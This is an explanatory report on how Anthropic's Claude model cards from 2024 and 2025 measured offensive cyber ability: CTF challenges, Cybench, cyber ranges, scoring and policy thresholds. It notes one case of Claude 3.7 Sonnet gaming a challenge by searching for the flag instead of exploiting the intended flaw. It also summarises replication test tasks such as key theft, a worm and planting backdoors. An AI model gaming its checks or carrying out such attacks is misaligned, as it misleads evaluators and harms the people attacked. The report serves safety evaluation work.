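# Offensive cyber findings in Claude's model cards, 2024 to 2025

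## What are Claude's model cards, and how do they test for hacking ability?

A model card, or system card, is the document in which an AI developer reports what a new model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes one with each model, and since March 2024 the cards have covered how well Claude can find flaws in software, exploit them and break into networks. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the March 2024 card, reports that Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, made no meaningful progress on expert hacking tasks unless the testers gave it hints. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that eighteen months later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, when given ten attempts at each. These results come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but the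 ten-attempt score on Cybench had more than doubled since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9%.

### The policy behind the cards

Anthropic runs these tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. The RSP sets capability thresholds for dangerous abilities, and when a model reaches one, Anthropic must apply stronger protections. These protections are grouped into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). At ASL-2, the tier for Claude 3, Anthropic secured the model's files against opportunistic thieves and ran automated detection for prompts about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

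The RSP sets no formal threshold for cyber at any level, as Anthropic noted in the card for those two models, so the level is not a grade for hacking. Hacking scores contribute to an overall judgement but do not trigger a level by themselves.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gives the fullest account of how the company makes that judgement. Testers ran the evaluations on six versions of the model from different points in its training. An internal team, the Frontier Red Team, wrote up the results, and a second team challenged the write-up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided the safety level. They saw the highest score that any version had reached. The public card mostly gives the released version's scores, which can be lower.

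Anthropic tests Claude for hacking ability partly because the skill develops whether or not anyone wants it. The company describes Claude's early success at finding and exploiting flaws as a byproduct of building a generally useful assistant, and a model that is good at reading and writing code already has much of the skill needed to find mistakes in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the harms that the tests are meant to give warning of. Unskilled groups might carry out attacks that used to need experts. Small attacks, such as ransomware against small firms, might become more common. A model might also strengthen advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are highly skilled, well-funded attack groups that often work for a state.

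A developer also has access that outsiders lack, including to versions of the model without safety training. This matters because a model that refuses to hack will look like one that can't. But the developer also wants to sell the model, which gives it a conflict of interest when it runs the tests. Outside testers provide a partial check. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and published their own cyber results in November 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

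The table lists the model cards from 2024 and 2025. Later models have already surpassed the last model listed, Claude Opus 4.5. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports scores on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software. Opus 4.5 scored 0.51, and Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 0.83.

| Model | Date of card | Kinds of cyber test | Scores published? |
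|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Expert vulnerability discovery and exploit development | One score; the rest in words |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Capture-the-flag challenges | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Capture-the-flag challenges in five categories | Not in the card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench, cyber ranges | Yes |
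| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench, cyber ranges | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench, CyberGym, cyber ranges | Yes, for comparison in the Sonnet 4.5 card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Capture-the-flag challenges, Cybench, CyberGym, cyber ranges; informal trials of patching | Yes, mostly as charts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
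| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CyberGym; others not confirmed | CyberGym score in a later card |

The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, reports that Anthropic tested the model against numerical "thresholds of concern" it had set in advance, and that the model stayed below them. The addendum gives neither the thresholds nor the scores, so readers can't check this result.

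### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most of the tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The organiser prepares a system with a weakness and hides a secret string, called the flag, inside it. Whoever retrieves the flag solves the challenge.

In an invented example, the player receives a diary program that opens only with a password, along with a scrap of text, "wxolsv". The organiser made the scrap by moving each letter of a word three places forward in the alphabet. Moving the letters back gives "tulips", which opens the diary. Its only page reads "flag{rainy_tuesday}", and the player submits that string to score the point. Real challenges can take a skilled person hours, but they are scored the same way.

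A computer can check whether the string matches, so the testers can run a challenge as often as they like. But a match shows only that the model found the string. In one challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flag by searching the file system, without exploiting the flaw that the challenge was about. Anthropic described this as a way to "cheat", and its testers read some of the transcripts to catch such cases.

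The cards sort challenges by the skill they call for:

- Web: finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.
- Crypto: finding flaws in encryption and the protocols around it (nothing to do with digital currencies).
- Pwn: exploiting insecure software on a remote server to gain higher privileges or run code there.
- Rev, short for reverse engineering: working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code.
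- Forensics: reconstructing past events from logs, files and other records.
- Network: surveying several connected machines and exploiting flaws across them.

Anthropic treated the network challenges, together with larger simulated networks, as the main indicators of catastrophic risk, and used the web, crypto and pwn challenges to judge lesser dangers such as ransomware. The categories are small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given thirteen pwn challenges, eight in web, and four each in crypto, rev and network, so one more success in network would have raised that category's score by 25 percentage points.

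The model works with much the same tools as a human security tester. Its machine runs Kali, a version of Linux for security work, with standard programs installed for taking compiled software apart, inspecting network traffic and trying out known exploits. It also has a code editor and can keep several terminals (text windows for typing commands) open at once. The model decides what to run, reads the output and tries again. For each challenge, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 only basic instructions about the goal. The testers also checked whether refusals lowered the scores and found that they did not.

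### What repeated attempts do to a score

A language model does not do the same thing every time, so a single run says little about a hard challenge. The cards therefore often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

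The same model gets a higher pass@k score when it is allowed more attempts. If it succeeds 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@10 is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), and its pass@30 is about 79% (1 − 0.95^30).

Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in a program copied to their own computer can fail twenty-nine times unnoticed and still succeed on the thirtieth attempt, so the 79% is the relevant figure for them. Retrying is also cheap, since Anthropic put the cost of thirty attempts at one CyberGym task at about $45. For an intruder inside a company's live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm or get the hole closed, so the 5% fits their situation much better. A high pass@30 can therefore be alarming evidence that a model can find vulnerabilities but rather weak evidence that it can attack a live network.

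The formula can mislead when the score covers a whole set of challenges, because the score averages over easy and hard ones. If a model always solves half of a set and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@30 are both 50%. Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench partly fit this pattern. If every challenge had offered the same independent chance of success on each attempt, a score of 76.5% at ten attempts would have risen to almost 99% at thirty. Anthropic reported that the model scored above 80% with thirty attempts. Many of the challenges still unsolved after ten attempts were therefore hard for the model in a way that more attempts did not fix, or at least not quickly.

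### How hard is a challenge?

A count of solved challenges means little without some idea of their difficulty. For its private challenges, Anthropic uses the SOLVE score, a difficulty rating from 0 to 10 devised by Irregular (called Pattern Labs until 2025), the security firm that built many of them. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, an assessor who already knows the solution answers a fixed set of questions about how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard a working exploit is to build, and how much specialist knowledge all this takes. Each of these four factors gets a score out of 10, and a formula combines them into a total close to the highest of the four. This is sensible because one very hard step is enough to stop most people.

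| Band | SOLVE score | Who can usually solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0–3.9 | A newcomer to security research |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | An experienced researcher |
| Hard | 7.0–8.9 | An expert researcher |
| Expert | 9.0–10.0 | Someone with top research skills |

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card also ties the difficulty bands to how long a human would need, with under three hours for Easy and three to five for Medium. Not every card gives such times. The testers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only Easy and Medium challenges. They would have moved on to harder ones if it had solved Medium challenges in network, pwn and at least one other category within thirty attempts, or if experts had judged that it would significantly help unsophisticated attackers.

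Irregular checked its SOLVE scores against 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian competition. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale), which is a good fit on a small sample. The firm acknowledges that SOLVE is structured judgement, that two experts may disagree, and that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model. It also says the published version does not properly cover reverse engineering or simulated network attacks. Anthropic still sorted its rev and network challenges into SOLVE bands, so the labels in those two categories are less trustworthy than the ones in pwn.

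Cybench has its own Easy, Medium and Hard ratings, based on how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original competition. Anthropic counted a challenge as Hard if that took an hour and a half or more. These ratings are separate from the SOLVE bands, so a model that does well on Cybench's Hard challenges may still fail those rated Hard on the SOLVE scale.

### Challenges, benchmarks and ranges

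A challenge is one prepared problem with one flag. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a common scoring method, which lets different developers compare their models. Cybench, for instance, contains 40 CTF challenges from four competitions. It is public, which helps with comparison, but also means its challenges may end up in a model's training data. This is a reason to commission private challenges as well, and Anthropic stressed that its partners had written every challenge in the pwn category from scratch. Anthropic did not consider the Cybench results essential to its judgement of risk.

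In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular writes that early tests of AI models were multiple-choice quizzes, and that the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges that followed were "harder but often unrealistic". Unlike a CTF player, an intruder often doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find or roughly where to look, and has to get through many stages in a row.

A cyber range is meant to test that longer job. It is a simulated network in which the model must get in, move from machine to machine and extract particular data. Anthropic's ranges have 25 to 50 machines. Anthropic scored Sonnet 4.5 on whether it obtained at least one critical asset, what share of them it obtained, and in how many of five trials it got any. A model can do well on separate challenges and still fail on a range, because an attack of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success and no second try, works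 only about 35% of the time. Irregular has since extended its rating to such cases, and its *Introducing SOLVE+* starts from the point that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is only one of the abilities a full operation needs.

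## What did the cards of 2024 find?

In March 2024, Anthropic's cyber tests were much narrower than a cyber range. Testers gave Claude 3 Opus code containing an advanced flaw and checked whether the model could find or exploit it. Opus could do little without help, and Anthropic put the whole Claude 3 family at ASL-2. Anthropic released two more cards that year, both for versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported progress and the same safety level but no cyber scores. The American and British AI safety institutes supplied the first detailed numbers in November.

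### The cyber threshold for Claude 3

Anthropic still had a formal cyber threshold at this point, which it later dropped. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it succeeded in at least one of five attempts in at least two of six classes of test, and if expert security researchers then read the successful transcripts and judged that they showed a security researcher's intuition. The tests covered expert vulnerability discovery, in which the model had to identify a flaw and its location in the code, and expert exploit development, in which it had to write a working exploit that produced a specified effect. Some of the code might be obfuscated, or deliberately hard to read. Anthropic did not explain how these two kinds of test divided into six classes.

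One success in five attempts is a low bar within a single class, since a model that succeeds 13% of the time has about an even chance of clearing it. A low bar suits an early warning, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. The test was still difficult because the tasks were hard, a model had to succeed in two classes, and experts reviewed the transcripts.

Opus scored 30% on one of the discovery tasks, but Anthropic did not say what the percentage measured. If it was the share of attempts that succeeded, Opus had about an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so it would probably have met the threshold for that class. Anthropic reported no score for any other class. Its expert advisers discounted the 30% because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step of characterising the flaw.

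These are good reasons to doubt that Opus could have found the flaw alone. They matter less if a skilled attacker does the early work and supplies the hints. Anthropic also knew when it designed the test that the model would start from the last step, so it could have decided then how much weight to give a success.

In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024), Anthropic explained that it named worrying results in advance, rather than judging results afterwards, partly so that pressure to release products would not loosen its standards. The cyber threshold depended on expert review of transcripts, which Anthropic described in the same document as less rigorous and reproducible than its other methods, though still valuable.

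Anthropic found that without hints, Claude 3 Opus tried generic exploits and misread the code, especially where the designers had made variables or the order of operations counterintuitive to an inexperienced researcher. With detailed hints about the structure of the exploit, it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections. So Opus was fairly good at writing an exploit once someone had explained the idea, but poor at finding the idea itself. Anthropic thought better prompting and further training might fix some of these failures.

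### The security tasks in the replication tests

Anthropic also tested whether Opus could operate with nobody there to stop it, by gathering resources, exploiting security flaws and deceiving people. It called this autonomous replication and adaptation. Three of the five tasks were attacks in their own right:

- stealing users' access keys from a mock online service through SQL injection, a common attack that slips commands into a database
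- building a copycat of Anthropic's own service that stole the key of anyone who connected to it
- writing a simple worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, for use against machines with no defences

In the other two, the model had to plant a hidden backdoor in a popular web toolkit and train one into an open language model.

Opus passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and Anthropic would have treated passes on half the tasks as a warning sign for ASL-3. With five tasks, that meant three passes, and Opus had at most two.

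Anthropic did not report the result for each task, so readers can't tell how Opus did on the SQL injection or the worm. Opus passed an easier version of the copycat task, in which it did not have to register a misspelled web address or put the service online. The British institute later used a task similar to the full version in its software tests and estimated that it would take an expert about an hour. Anthropic attributed most of Opus's failures to a lack of persistence and creativity, made-up facts, trouble with debugging, and simple mistakes.

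The testers sometimes used easier versions to save effort. A model that fails the easier version would presumably fail the full one, but a model that passes it might still fail the full one. They also stopped before ten attempts in some cases where Opus kept making no progress. This makes the count slightly weaker evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 10% will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time and ten in a row 35% of the time. But the testers could also see how far each attempt got, and repeated failures that never come close are better evidence of inability than repeated near misses.

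### The May 2024 evaluations report

In May 2024, Anthropic published a separate report on its evaluations of Claude 3 Opus. It used the terms "red line" for an ability that would require ASL-3 protections and "yellow line" for a more cautious limit below it. A commenter in *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explained that yellow-line tests are easier to build or run, and that a model that fails them would also fail the red-line tests. The commenter's example was a replication task without the step of registering a misspelled web address. If a model passes the yellow-line tests, the commenter wrote, Anthropic must pause training and deployment until it has stronger protections or has shown with new tests that the model is still below the red line.

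Anthropic's teams also roughly estimated how much the tests might have missed. They put the chance that Opus would cross a cyber yellow line at 5%, given no further pretraining but three more months of work on elicitation (the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that bring out a model's full ability). Under the same conditions, they put the chance at 30% for replication, and at 30% for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

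The 5% suggests that the teams saw cyber as the least pressing of the three, but the figure is rough. A contributor to the estimates warned in *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that people might read too much confidence into the 30%. The contributor had been thinking of the yellow lines Anthropic would set for its next round of tests, while colleagues may have been thinking of the existing ones. The contributor had also learned in forecasting training to avoid very low probabilities, which may have raised the cyber figure.

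Anthropic also had an internal stress-testing team write a second opinion on whether the evaluations had failed to bring out everything Opus could do. The company shared this with its board and summarised it for the US Department of Commerce, but its public post did not give the team's conclusions. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that no tester can guarantee to have found all of a model's abilities, and that there is no clear line between trying very hard to bring out a dangerous ability and training the model to have it.

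### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June

Anthropic's policy required full testing when a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had less than four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus, the last model fully tested, so the policy did not require full tests. Anthropic tested it anyway, citing the value of practice and its voluntary commitments to governments.

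A compute trigger is easy to apply, but it measures the compute that goes into a model, not what the model can do. 3.5 Sonnet fell short of the trigger even though it solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. That matters for cyber because finding flaws in software depends heavily on understanding code. Anthropic partly addressed this with a rule that it would retest its most capable model every three months, regardless of compute.

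For cyber, the testers used CTF challenges in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. The unpublished "thresholds of concern" were meant to be conservative, so that a model would cross them before it reached the ASL-3 threshold. If 3.5 Sonnet had crossed one, Anthropic planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of the evaluations and outside experts as a council to decide whether the model needed more intensive tests or stronger protections. The model stayed below every threshold, so the council did not have to meet.

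The measurement was also less direct than it had been for Opus, where the testers had a version of the model that refused less often. This time the model had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so they used internal techniques to get answers out of it and estimated from those how it would have done without that training. Anthropic warned that the estimate might be too low, because a model can hedge its answer without openly refusing. Anthropic also reported that ability had risen since Opus in "risk-relevant areas", but did not say by how much, or whether cyber ability had risen as much as the others.

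### The upgraded model in October

Anthropic released an improved version of 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, a week after its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect. This model did not trigger the full tests either. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports tests on CTF challenges in pwn, reverse engineering, cryptography, web and network security. It says the model had improved at "certain types" of challenge, but does not identify them or give any scores. Anthropic judged that the model did not need ASL-3 protections. The company published some of the model's scores for comparison in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card the following February.

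The upgrade also added an ability that Anthropic calls computer use, which let the model look at a picture of the screen, move the mouse, click and type. Anthropic argued that this gave intruders little extra help because existing tools could already do most of what it made possible. Computer use might let a novice run attack scripts through windows and buttons, but a person who needed that much help would probably lack the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat.

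The argument is convincing for the model of October 2024. Hackers mostly work by typing commands, which Claude could already do. Claude was also still poor at using a screen. It completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, or 22% when it had more steps, while people complete about 72%. But Anthropic was considering only extreme threats, and a novice who can run a script may still do plenty of ordinary damage. The argument also depends on the human having to supply the missing knowledge, so it gets weaker as the model becomes able to supply it. Anthropic limited its conclusion to "this level of capability" and promised to look again as the skill improved.

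### What the government institutes measured

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own cyber tests on the upgraded model and shared early findings with Anthropic before the release. Both compared the model with the original 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. US AISI also compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview.

The British institute used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that it had experts write privately. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in security, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The scores are pass@10.

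| British tasks | Number of tasks | Upgraded 3.5 Sonnet | Original 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert level | 29 | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| Apprentice level | 14 | 36% | 29% | 0% |
| Network operations, non-expert level | 18 | 72% | 61% | 28% |

The 90% is less alarming than it sounds because a capable programmer could be expected to manage these tasks. At apprentice level, the upgraded model solved five tasks, one more than the original. The clearest gain was in exploiting flaws at the non-expert level, where the score rose from 59% to 82% on 17 tasks.

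The model failed all four of the harder network tasks and all eight of the harder tasks in planning and carrying out an attack, although US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that they had not tested planning and execution thoroughly. Models have since become far more capable. In a 2026 assessment that appears in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

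The British testers then revisited three tasks that the model had failed, to see how much help it needed. In a network task, it found every device and, once it understood the goal, made a correct plan, but it could not carry the plan out even with a person guiding it. In a web task, it did not produce a working exploit even after the testers gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code. In the third, it regularly found two of the three flaws but could not exploit the central cryptographic one, even with hints.

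This is almost the reverse of what Anthropic saw in Claude 3 Opus, which could get close to a working script once it had the idea. But the tasks differed, and three cases are too few to show that the newer model had a different weakness. They do show that hints did not guarantee success, and that the model could sometimes plan an attack it could not complete.

US AISI ran Cybench, giving each model ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges and up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). Average scores on a single attempt were 26.5% for the upgraded Sonnet, 25.3% for the original, 25.8% for o1-preview and 19.0% for GPT-4o. US AISI and UK AISI put the margin of error at around six percentage points, far larger than the gaps between the first three models.

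More attempts hardly helped, because the upgraded model solved most of the challenges either every time or never. It solved eight on all ten attempts, five on some attempts, and 27 on none. Challenges that were harder for people were also harder for the models, and none of the four models solved any of the 16 that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. A higher message limit would probably not have changed much either, since cutting it from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded model's score by less than one percentage point.

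The institutes were open about the limits of this work:

- They had only a short period of access, to a version of the model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried one basic design for the software that let the model use tools. Fixing two faults in the British setup raised the scores, so there may have been more ability to find.
- They had tuned that software mainly for the two Claude models. This makes it less likely that they missed a dangerous jump in Claude's ability, but it also makes the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.
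- The British tests left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access), the writing of malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. They included only a few tasks above apprentice level and none at the level of a state-backed group.
- Competition players are only a rough guide to what people in general can do.

The British institute also checked whether the model might have memorised the public challenges. The model did slightly worse on the private ones, which could be a sign of memorisation, but the gap was too small and uncertain to change the overall findings.

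### What Anthropic's cards left out

Anthropic's documents on Claude 3 Opus explained what the threshold was, why the experts thought the model had not met it, and what the model did wrong. The two cards for 3.5 Sonnet gave far less detail. They reported that the model's ability had gone up and that Anthropic did not find it dangerous, but readers could not judge whether it had passed easily or only just. None of the three cards compared Claude's hacking skill with that of another company's model. The comparison matters when deciding whether to release a model, because a new model gives attackers less if they can already get something as good elsewhere.

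The report by US AISI and UK AISI filled in much of this with scores, results for individual Cybench challenges, and evidence that the upgraded Sonnet was about level with o1-preview on that benchmark. It could not confirm Anthropic's verdict because the company had not published its thresholds, and the institutes stated that nobody should read their results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. Still, the model solved about a third of the tasks meant for someone early in a security career, which looks far below the expert skill that Anthropic's March threshold described.

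Readers in 2024 also had little idea of how fast Claude was improving. The institutes compared two versions released four months apart and found differences within the margin of error on most of their tests. Anthropic had seen a much steeper rise on the InterCode CTF challenges, a public set designed for high-school competitions. Its *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* later disclosed that Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of them to nearly all in less than a year. Anthropic had also built new challenges to make sure that the model was not just remembering the answers.

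## Why did Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyber capability?

Anthropic dropped its formal cyber threshold in October 2024, when it rewrote the RSP. It said in the new version that it could not yet tell how much hacking ability should trigger stronger protections, or what those protections should be, and that defenders might benefit from the same ability. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card of February 2025, it also questioned whether the harm would be large enough to count as catastrophic. Anthropic kept testing its models for hacking ability, but no result obliged it to strengthen their protections.

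### Cyber in the first policy

The original RSP (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect that September, named cyber threats alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as ways people might misuse a model. A model needed ASL-3 protections if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a model directly caused and which would not have happened without it.

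This rule covered hacking in principle, but Anthropic had no test for it yet. The company was working on tests for biological weapons first and expected to start on cyber soon, with help from outside experts. It warned that such tests were hard to build and that people still disagreed about threat models, which describe who might use a model to cause harm and what harm they might cause. The threshold for Claude 3 followed six months later.

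Anthropic also noted in 2023 that it might move a model back from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against national security risks improved, and it gave cyber defences as an example. A year later, it treated the mere possibility of better defences as a reason to wait before setting a threshold.

### The change of October 2024

In the rewritten policy, Anthropic set formal thresholds for two abilities: helping people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research. Cyber was the only entry on a separate list of abilities that needed "significant investigation" and might require stronger safeguards than ASL-2. In a footnote, Anthropic said it did not understand persuasion, another candidate, well enough to make any commitment.

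The entry, headed "Cyber Operations", covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic gave three examples:

- finding new chains of zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about
- developing complex malware
- running large network intrusions that are hard to detect

This describes Anthropic's fear fairly clearly, and it isn't obviously vaguer than the CBRN threshold, which depends on whether a model can "significantly help" someone. But Anthropic expected different things of defenders in the two cases. It justified the CBRN threshold partly by saying there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same rate. For cyber, it thought that by the time models reached the worrying level, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because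 defenders were using the same abilities.

Anthropic attributed its choice of priorities to commissioned research, talks with experts and forecasters, and discussions with other AI companies, but it did not report in the policy what these sources had concluded about cyber. In the list of changes at the end of the document, it explained why it had downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, but it did not mention cyber. Nowhere in the policy did it explain why it had stopped using the cyber threshold it had applied to Claude 3.

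Anthropic revised the policy again in March 2025, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), and in May, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). By May the policy had four thresholds instead of two, with a lower and a higher one each for CBRN weapons and AI research. Version 2.2 kept the October 2024 wording on cyber.

### What Anthropic had to do

Under the 2024 entry and its 2025 successor, Anthropic committed itself to four things:

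- consulting experts on how models might both strengthen cyberattacks and help to prevent them
- considering whether to limit access to models with advanced cyber skills, or release them in phases
- testing models, either before or after release
- documenting any notable results alongside its main reports on a model's abilities

Anthropic also hoped to publish updates about every six months.

These modest duties required Anthropic to consider limits on access, but not to adopt any. Anthropic could also release a model before testing it, though the 2025 cards report tests from before release. The policy did not specify the tests, the score that would cause concern or the safeguards that would follow, and its only timeline for deciding these was "a future iteration".

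Without a formal threshold for cyber capability, Anthropic also didn't have to show that a model fell below one. Where a formal threshold existed, the company had to show that a model was far enough below it or treat the model as if it had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the CBRN threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Similar uncertainty about hacking would not have required any added protections.

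Opus 4's ASL-3 protections did not solve this problem. They included stronger security against theft of the model, which would help keep any dangerous ability away from thieves. But the policy required the protections on use to resist attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which for Opus 4 was help with CBRN weapons, and Anthropic described its new measures as focused particularly on biological risk. The ASL-3 designation therefore did not guarantee equally strong barriers against using the model to hack.

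The introductions to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 cards can give the impression that cybersecurity had the same standing as CBRN weapons and autonomy. Anthropic wrote in both that the RSP required comprehensive testing in all three areas before release, and that tests in each area helped determine the safety level. However, the RSP itself allowed cyber testing after release and tied no safety level to the results.

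### Could hacking cause a catastrophe?

Anthropic wrote in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that it was uncertain whether the risk from cyber uplift "crosses the catastrophic threshold in expectation". Judging a risk in expectation means multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. For instance, a 1% chance of an attack costing $500 billion has an expected cost of $5 billion. Thousands of small, likely attacks may therefore add more to the total than one very large but unlikely attack.

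Anthropic's estimates in the Claude 4 card three months later show why this was hard to settle. It estimated that the average attack a large company has to repair does between a few million and tens of millions of dollars in damage, and that all cyberattacks together have a direct cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

The mark Anthropic set in 2023 was "hundreds of billions of dollars", taken here to mean at least $200 billion. Anthropic's range for the current annual cost of cyberattacks is $100 billion to $1 trillion. To add $200 billion, AI would have to triple the damage if the low figure is right, but increase it by only a fifth if the high figure is right. The same percentage rise in cybercrime could therefore fall well short of the mark or go far past it. In either case, at $10 million per attack, reaching the mark would take 20,000 more successful attacks on large companies.

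It is also unclear whether separate attacks should be added together. Anthropic's 2023 definition referred to events of that magnitude, and 20,000 ransomware attacks on different companies are not one event. For most of them, nobody could show that the attack depended on the model. The policy was written with single disasters in mind, so it is poorly suited to harm spread across many attacks.

Anthropic's doubt about whether a formal threshold was needed was reasonable, but it could also support setting one, because if the higher estimate of current losses is right, a fairly small increase would be enough. Anthropic also treated doubt about CBRN weapons as a reason to apply protections, but doubt about cyber as a reason to keep studying the problem. Its expectation that defenders would benefit from AI too can justify some of that difference, but only if they benefit at least as much and as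 quickly as attackers.

Anthropic's fullest defence of the decision in the Claude 4 card is its statement that it believed cyber "requires ongoing assessment". This describes what the company would do instead of setting a threshold, but doesn't explain why it could not do both.

### Which attackers did Anthropic worry about?

Anthropic's threat models grew from one main concern to several over 2025, and they came to include states, which its main concern in February did not cover.

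| Card | Who might gain from the model | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | Unsophisticated groups outside government | Far more attacks, or more frequent destructive ones |
| Claude 4, May: informal "ASL-3" | Unsophisticated groups; elite groups running more operations at once | Known kinds of attack with catastrophic economic costs; many more small attacks |
| Claude 4, May: informal "ASL-4" | States with few resources; existing expert groups and state programmes | More frequent state-level disruption; more high-impact operations |
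| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | Unsophisticated groups; attackers of small and medium-sized firms; APTs and states | More high-consequence attacks; dramatically more small ones; more or worse attacks of the most advanced kind |

In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic used "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as shorthand for two degrees of danger, because the RSP tied no cyber capability to either level. Its ASL-4 concern was that AI might let a poorly resourced state operate like a top-tier APT. Anthropic thought this was most likely if models matched or surpassed human experts at the advanced stages of an attack, such as finding new vulnerabilities and building exploits for them.

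For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described what a model would need to do in each of its three scenarios. To help unsophisticated groups carry out serious attacks, a model would have to automate most of the attack from beginning to end. To multiply smaller attacks such as ransomware, it would have to automate much of the scouting and the attack itself, and sometimes produce fairly sophisticated malicious code. To help an APT, it would need a very high level of skill, but perhaps for only a small part of the operation, because the group could do the rest.

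A model that fails to get through a simulated network by itself probably can't yet guide an unskilled criminal through a whole attack, but it might still be very useful to an expert team that needs one difficult exploit. A hard exploitation challenge would give better warning of that second danger. A single threshold based on either kind of test would therefore miss some of the danger. Separate thresholds for separate attackers would solve much of this problem, and Anthropic already had similar thresholds for CBRN weapons, one for people with basic training and another for state programmes.

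The cyber section of the Sonnet 4.5 card dropped both the damage estimates and the informal levels. Yet Anthropic wrote in the card's introduction that it had tested the model against ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds in several areas, including cyber, and that Sonnet 4.5 remained well below the ASL-4 thresholds in all of them. Later in the card, it confirmed that the RSP defined no cyber threshold. The claim about cyber can therefore only refer to an informal standard, which Anthropic did not specify in the card.

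### The gate for harder tests

The closest thing to a cyber threshold in the 2025 cards was a rule that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would face harder tests if it solved Medium challenges in network, pwn and at least one other category. Anthropic chose network and pwn because it considered those skills essential for scaling up basic attacks. It called the harder tests "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", meaning that a poor enough result would show that the model lacked ASL-4 abilities.

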